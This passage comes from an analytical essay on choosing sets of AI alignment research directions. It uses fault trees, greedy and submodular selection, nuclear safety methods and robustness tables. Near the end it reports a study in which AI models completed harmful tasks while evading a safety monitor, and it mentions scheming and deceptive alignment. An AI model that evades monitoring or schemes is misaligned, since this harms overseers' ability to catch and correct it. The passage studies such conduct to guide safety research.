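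It also lists obstacles to full reverse-engineering. SAEs leave part of every activation unexplained, and there is no sign that this error will go away. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts can compensate, which makes the result unclear. Newer models also reason in long chains and use outside tools, which makes the whole process much harder to trace.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) replied within days. The paper, by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team writing in a personal capacity, compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a proper debugger, which shows the programmer at once how many of their assumptions were wrong. It argues that full understanding would matter most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, as when a model might be scheming. Full understanding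 should also carry over better to future systems, because a developer who knows why a safety method works has a better idea of when it will stop working.

The post disputes the idea that ambitious work lacks feedback. A circuit is the part of a network that researchers think produces a behaviour, and they can test it by disabling everything else and checking whether the behaviour remains. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Newer work explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. The post acknowledges that the comparison isn't quite fair, because the newer circuits come from small models trained from scratch to be easier to understand.

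Every existing technique still scores zero on the strictest tests, so researchers have to use weaker ones to see any progress. Under the post's plan, researchers would first produce an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's small language model from 2018, then use what they learn to attempt GPT-2. According to the post, some present methods will never work on the largest models but are valuable as enabling work because of what they make possible later.

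Critics of the pragmatic approach doubt that anyone can judge foundational work by present tasks. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* wrote that the most important breakthroughs almost never have a path to impact that anyone can identify beforehand, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to plan one. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small steps. Both could be right, since a few breakthroughs might account for much of the value while most projects still do better with a plan. A third commenter pointed out that the kind of curiosity the first had praised also drove much of the AI progress that now causes concern.

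*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 personal blog post by Yogesh, makes a more specific objection. Researchers who study a model's internals take on extra work, but then have to beat simpler methods on a practical measure. Projects survive if they improve results on that measure, whether or not anyone has learned how the model works. This is the zero-score problem again, because a method that needs several more advances to become useful will lose to simpler methods now.

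Google DeepMind partly addresses this problem by allowing a proxy task to be a test of understanding, such as predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving someone. Foundational work can then qualify if it can make any correct prediction about a real model. Work that can't yet do so still doesn't qualify, and the team is wary of tiny models and toy problems, where proponents of the ambitious programme want to begin.

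The two sides disagree less than their posts' titles suggest. Google DeepMind calls ambitious reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and wants some of the field to continue with undirected research. But it thinks the next researcher should probably move towards practical tasks, because too many people already prefer curiosity-driven work. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* thinks complete human understanding of an AI system is unattainable, but still wanted most of the ambitious projects in the overall portfolio because they seem likely to produce new tools and to apply to very different future systems.

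They disagree mainly about whether the remaining work will arrive in time. Another commenter on the ambitious post set out the case that it will: there are reasonably promising projects, powerful AI may be more than a few years away, and AI systems may be able to do much of the research. The commenter guessed that opponents mostly reject the claim about promising projects, and argued that a project should count as "promising" if it could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, perhaps with a great deal of AI labour, even if it seems limited today. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* also asks whether the tools will be ready in time, meaning before developers widely deploy superintelligent models. It argues that they can be, though Goodfire is an interpretability company and has an interest in that conclusion.

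In the three-event example, this is a disagreement about π, and neither side's evidence settles it. The disappointing results with SAEs show that one method did less than its developers hoped and that they took too long to notice, but they don't rule out reaching full understanding another way. The smaller circuits are real progress, but they come from small models built for the purpose, and nobody knows how many more steps a useful audit of the largest models would take. The possibility of automated research makes π harder to estimate, because AI systems good enough to speed up interpretability might also bring the dangerous models sooner.

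The pragmatic claim about the next researcher also depends on how many people already do ambitious work, which Google DeepMind says is hard to tell. It has the impression that most of the field favours curiosity-driven research, but it isn't sure how much of that is really an attempt at reverse-engineering. If few people are attempting reverse-engineering, the case for moving the next researcher away from it is weaker, even for someone who shares the team's doubts that it will succeed.

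## How can a set of directions be chosen instead of a ranking?

Suppose training, audit design and interpretability each cost one grant, and a funder can afford two. Training removes the most risk alone, so a funder who follows the ranking pays for it first. Adding either audit design or interpretability then removes only another 0.006, which brings the risk down to 0.042. The eight combinations calculated at the start include a better pair, audit design and interpretability, which together bring the risk down to 0.036.

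Ranking again after the first grant doesn't help, because half the money has already gone to training. A better score wouldn't help either. Training is the best single grant but isn't part of the best pair, so no fixed order of the three directions is right for both budgets.

The funder could also work backwards, starting with all three directions and repeatedly dropping the one whose loss would matter least. This finds the best pair but fails when there is money for only one grant. The table gives the remaining risk in brackets.

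| Grants | Adding the best next direction | Dropping the least useful one | Best set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training (0.048) | Audit design or interpretability (0.084) | Training (0.048) |
| 2 | Training and one other (0.042) | Audit design and interpretability (0.036) | Audit design and interpretability (0.036) |
| 3 | All (0.018) | All (0.018) | All (0.018) |

The only safe method is to compare whole sets of directions that fit the budget. Adding the complementary pair to the ranking as a package isn't enough. Training removes 0.048 of risk per grant and the package removes 0.030, so training still comes first, and the funder then has too little left for the package.

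### When is it safe to choose one step at a time?

Computer scientists call it a greedy choice to pick the best next item at every step. Greedy choices work tolerably well when directions are substitutes. The exact condition is submodularity, which means that a direction never adds more to a large set than it would add to a smaller set contained in it. If S is part of a larger set U, and direction i is in neither, then

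v(S and i) − v(S) ≥ v(U and i) − v(U).

Every pair of directions must be substitutes or neutral, whatever else the funder supports. Checking pairs under present conditions is not enough, because a third event can reverse the sign of an interaction, as it did for the three reviewers.

George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved in 1978 that a greedy choice of k directions then achieves at least 1 − (1 − 1/k)^k of the value of the best k, provided that the directions cost the same and adding one never lowers the total value. This minimum is 75% for two directions and about 70% for three, and it never falls below 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

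To prove this, let B be the value of the best set of k directions and V the value of what the funder has chosen so far. Adding the whole best set would bring the value to at least B, a gain of at least B − V. Under submodularity, directions never add more together than the sum of what they add separately, so the k separate gains must total at least B − V. At least one direction therefore adds (B − V)/k or more by itself, and the greedy choice adds at least as much. Each step closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to B, so at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original gap is left after k steps.

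Greedy choices can come close to this limit. Suppose that harmful requests come in two equally common types. One filter stops every request of the first type, another stops every request of the second, and a third stops 52% of each. A developer who can use only two filters and chooses greedily picks the third one first, because 52% is the best single result. Adding either of the other filters then stops another 24% of all harmful requests, for a total of 76%, whereas the first two filters together would have stopped them all.

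For complements, the proof fails where it adds up the separate gains, because the joint gain can be larger than their sum. In the three-event example, the greedy pair still achieves 90% of the best pair's value, but greedy selection can do much worse. If the present audit plan and tools both fail every time (a = t = 1), audit design and interpretability each achieve nothing alone, but together they reduce the risk from 0.1 to 0.036. If the only other options are two small projects that each remove 0.001 of some unrelated risk, a greedy funder would choose those two and get 3% of the best pair's value. That share approaches zero as the small projects get smaller.

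### Working from the cut sets

Nuclear engineers can use top event prevention analysis to build sets directly from the fault tree. *Top Event Prevention Analysis Using a Concept of Margin* (Youngblood, Blanchard and Diaconeasa, 2024) dates the method to 1988. Its first purpose was to identify which equipment needed special treatment to prevent a radioactive release from a waste-handling facility.

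The analyst lists the minimal cut sets and decides how many events in each one the plan must prevent. A strict rule might be to prevent two events out of three, so that the accident still doesn't happen if one safeguard fails. The analyst then looks for prevention sets, which are the smallest collections of events that satisfy the rule for every cut set, and chooses among them mainly by cost.

In the three-event example, the cut sets are {M, A} and {M, T}. If the rule is to prevent at least one event in each, the requirement is

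(M or A) and (M or T) = M or (A and T).

The prevention sets are therefore {M} and {A, T}. Audit failure and tool failure appear only as a pair. The derivation uses no probabilities. If the rule requires both events in each cut set, the only prevention set is {M, A, T}. When two safeguards share a cause of failure, that cause is a cut set by itself, so every prevention set has to include it.

*Applying risk models to formulation of safety cases* (Youngblood, 1998) compared this method with importance measures as a way to classify components. Youngblood said the method aims to find the design elements that are necessary and sufficient for a desired level of protection. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards agreed that the approach may provide useful defence in depth.

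Multiplying everything out at once for a plant model with 100,000 cut sets and three options for each would produce 3^100,000 terms, so analysts add one cut set at a time and simplify as they go.

For research, the main weakness is that the method treats an event as either prevented or not. {M} is the smaller prevention set and looks cheaper, but the training work in the example only halves m, which leaves a risk of 0.048, while the pair leaves 0.036. For a similar reason, Youngblood and colleagues say that analysts need to test the candidate sets on the full risk model, because the rule applies to each cut set separately, not to the total risk. In their experience, the candidates generally pass.

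### Portfolios of safety measures

Another method compares sets by their cost and the risk they leave. Mancuso, Compare and colleagues offer it as an alternative to importance measures in *Portfolio optimization of safety measures for reducing risks in nuclear systems* (2017). In their slides, *Bayesian approach for safety barrier portfolio optimization* (2017), they object that experts usually interpret the importance measures and choose actions before considering costs and practical limits, so the final plan may not be the best available.

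The method first converts the fault tree into a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows how each event's probability depends on the events that influence it. The network can represent failures that aren't independent and components that can be partly broken. An algorithm then searches portfolios of safety measures for the one that leaves the least risk at each level of cost.

Mancuso and colleagues tested the method on the airlock of a CANDU reactor, a Canadian design. At several levels of cost, their portfolios left considerably less risk than measures chosen by importance. A full search can't do worse than a ranking in the same model, because it includes every set the ranking could produce. The useful finding is therefore the size of the difference, though it comes from only one system. A later paper, *Portfolio optimization of safety measures for the prevention of time-dependent accident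 scenarios* (2019), extends the method to accidents that develop over time.

Costs can make a complementary pair unaffordable. If interpretability cost two grants instead of one, a funder with two grants could not fund both it and audit design. The best choice would then be training and audit design, which would leave a risk of 0.042.

Some engineers instead include the budget in measures of joint importance. *Mixed reliability importance-based solving algorithm design for the cost-constrained reliability optimization model* (2023) does this for pairs of components, then combines the result with a single-component measure. When all improvements cost the same, the combined measure identifies the two components most worth improving together. The paper also uses it to guide a search algorithm for larger systems.

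### A procedure for alignment research

Ten research directions form 45 pairs and 1,024 possible sets, including the empty set. It would be impractical for experts to estimate the risk under every set. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) report in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that a single risk model, often with tens of parameters, can take experts up to a month of part-time work.

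A fault tree makes most of those judgements unnecessary. The analyst lists the basic events that each direction would change, and experts estimate each event's new probability if the work succeeds. The tree then determines how changes to different events combine, including which pairs don't interact.

Experts need to consider a pair only when the tree doesn't show how the two effects combine. This happens when both directions change the same event, or when one changes what the other achieves, as when interpretability work also shows auditors where to look. If four of the ten directions change m, three change a and three change t, only 12 of the 45 pairs share an event. The experts would then make 25 judgements: 10 about single directions, 12 about pairs and 3 about present probabilities. They might need to make a few more for pairs in which one direction helps another, and the analyst would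 have to extrapolate from pairs to three or four directions that change the same event.

The next step is to compute first-order and total-order scores, which takes 22 model runs for ten directions with the shortcut described earlier. If a direction's two scores are far apart, its interactions deserve more careful estimates. But low scores on both measures aren't a good reason to discard a direction. Suppose the present tools always fail and two teams propose identical work on audit design. Either proposal is worthless alone because the tools fail, and removing either one from the full set doesn't reduce the set's value because the other does the same job. Both proposals score zero on both measures, yet the best set may well contain one of them along with better tools.

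With ten directions, the analyst can avoid this problem by running the model for every set. A funder who can afford three of the ten has only 120 sets to compare. With 40 directions and money for four, there are 91,390 sets, which is still manageable for a small model.

Finally, the analyst should test the chosen set against errors in the estimates. For a simple test of the three-event example, suppose that at most one direction fails completely and the others work as planned:

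| What happens | Audit design and interpretability | Training and audit design | Training and interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All succeed | 0.036 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Training fails | 0.036 | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| Audit design fails | 0.084 | 0.048 | 0.042 |
| Interpretability fails | 0.084 | 0.042 | 0.048 |

If a funder can't assign probabilities to these four cases, the choice depends on the decision rule. Youngblood and colleagues describe several rules for threats whose likelihood nobody can estimate. Wald's rule is to choose the option with the best worst case, but it can't separate the three pairs here because the worst case is 0.084 for all of them. Savage's rule is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the difference between an option's result and the best result available in the same case. The largest regret is 0.042 for the complementary pair,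 audit design and interpretability, and 0.048 for the other pairs, so this rule narrowly favors the complementary pair. Laplace's rule gives the four cases equal weight, and it favors the other pairs because their average risk is 0.054, compared with 0.060 for the complementary pair.

The complementary pair is the best choice if all the research succeeds, but it is not clearly the best once research can fail, as with the earlier break-even probability of success. A funder should run this kind of test before acting on the result of any optimisation.

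### Do published models of AI risk measure joint importance?

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) contains the published model closest to what this procedure needs. Huang, Zhang and colleagues score an AI model's misaligned motives, its ability to cause harm and its ability to evade monitoring, then multiply the three scores, so a high result requires all three. They tested 13 AI models in 400 simulated cases, counting a failure when a model completed a harmful task without the monitor detecting it. The correlation between the models' overall scores and their average failure rates was 0.84.

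The researchers also tried two protections on one model, Qwen3.5-27B. They fine-tuned the model against its worst motives and told the monitor which kinds of evasion the model was most likely to use. They reported results for all four conditions needed to measure an interaction.

| | Ordinary monitor | Informed monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32% | 30% |
| Fine-tuned model | 25% | 22% |

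Fine-tuning alone reduced failures by 7 points, the informed monitor alone by 2, and both together by 10. The interaction is 1 point, which could be due to rounding. If each protection cut failures by a fixed proportion, as the multiplied score would suggest, the interaction should be about −0.4 points, making them very weak substitutes. With 400 cases per condition, the interaction's standard error would be roughly 4 points if the runs were independent, so the experiment can't distinguish weak complements from weak substitutes.

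In the same study, scoring motives one at a time and keeping those above a threshold produced a good set. Fine-tuning against only the worst motive reduced failures to 28%. Fine-tuning against the three motives above the threshold reduced them to 25%, as much as fine-tuning against all five did, and did less damage to the model's general abilities.

Huang and colleagues multiply the scores and leave finer interactions between motive, capability and evasion for later work. Their main text doesn't report joint or group importance, and other recent work is further from reporting either. Murray and colleagues designed their method to cover loss of control but have mainly applied it to cyber attacks. It identifies bottlenecks, the steps that most limit an attack, but leaves out some dependencies, such as the likely increase in attackers when success is more probable. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk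 Assessment for AI* (2025) lists network models of compound effects and interactions as future research.

Several publications assess risks or strategies one at a time. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes how analysts can rank single failure modes, such as deceptive alignment, by severity and probability. In *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026), experts ranked five scenarios by how much risk each one adds. They disagreed largely because they differed on how persuasive AI would be in each scenario. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) suggests trying to quantify how likely each of the most promising control strategies is to succeed. Those estimates would be useful inputs but wouldn't show which strategies work best together. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose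 AI* (2026) judges plausibility qualitatively and finds it weak. It attributes this to the immaturity of evaluation science and doesn't conclude that the risk is low.

None of these works appears to report joint or group importance for alignment research. An unpublished or less prominent model may do so, but that would be unusual, judging by *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which is based partly on a workshop with 22 experts. The paper says that most current models assume independent parameters, although this is rarely justified, and that analysts have few systematic ways to compare the importance of catastrophic scenarios.

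### Are the estimates good enough to optimise?

A reasonable objection is that nobody knows these probabilities well enough to optimise anything. Small changes in the assumptions can change a model's conclusions, and Jackson and colleagues warn that extra detail can give a false sense of accuracy. Modelling the dependencies between parameters can even introduce parameters so uncertain that they defeat the purpose.

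But a ranking has the same problem. It uses the same estimates of m, a and t, and also assumes that the directions don't interact. In the three-event example, the interaction of 0.036 doesn't need a separate estimate, because it follows from the structure of the tree and the effects that the ranking already uses. A funder who leaves it out is assuming it is zero, which is almost certainly wrong if an audit needs both a good plan and good tools.

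A more technical version of the objection is that picking the highest of many uncertain estimates tends to favour ones that are too high by chance. Comparing all 45 pairs of ten directions adds to this risk only through errors in the estimated interactions, because without interactions the best pair would be the top two directions in the ranking. This is a good reason to be sceptical of a set that wins only because an expert guessed at a large interaction, and to put more trust in interactions that follow from the structure of the tree.

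A choice can also be more reliable than the risk estimates behind it. In the three-event example, m is probably the hardest value to estimate, but every set's risk is proportional to it, so changing m doesn't change the order of the sets. Jackson and colleagues recommend comparing several models with different assumptions, and argue that agreement about which intervention is better can matter more for decisions than agreement about the amount of risk.

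In the three-event example, two analysts can disagree about the structure, and therefore about the risk and the sign of the interaction, yet still fund the same work. Suppose a second analyst thinks the audit fails only when the plan and the tools are both bad. An AND gate then replaces the OR gate, the starting risk falls from 0.096 to 0.064, and audit design and interpretability become substitutes. They are still the best pair, leaving a risk of 0.004, compared with 0.008 for training paired with either of them.

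Jackson and colleagues also mention checking whether Shapley values keep the same order when different experts supply the estimates. This is a useful test of a model's consistency, but it shouldn't replace comparing sets. In the original example, training has the highest Shapley value, so funding the two directions with the highest values would miss the best pair, even if the order were stable.

When different models or experts favour different sets, the funder can look for the estimate that causes the disagreement. In the original example, a likely candidate is how much interpretability work would improve the tools. With the other effects unchanged, audit design and interpretability are the best pair only if the work brings t below 0.275. The planned value is 0.2, so training and audit design would be the better pair if the improvement fell short by a fairly small amount. A pilot study of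 the tools could therefore be worth paying for before committing both grants.
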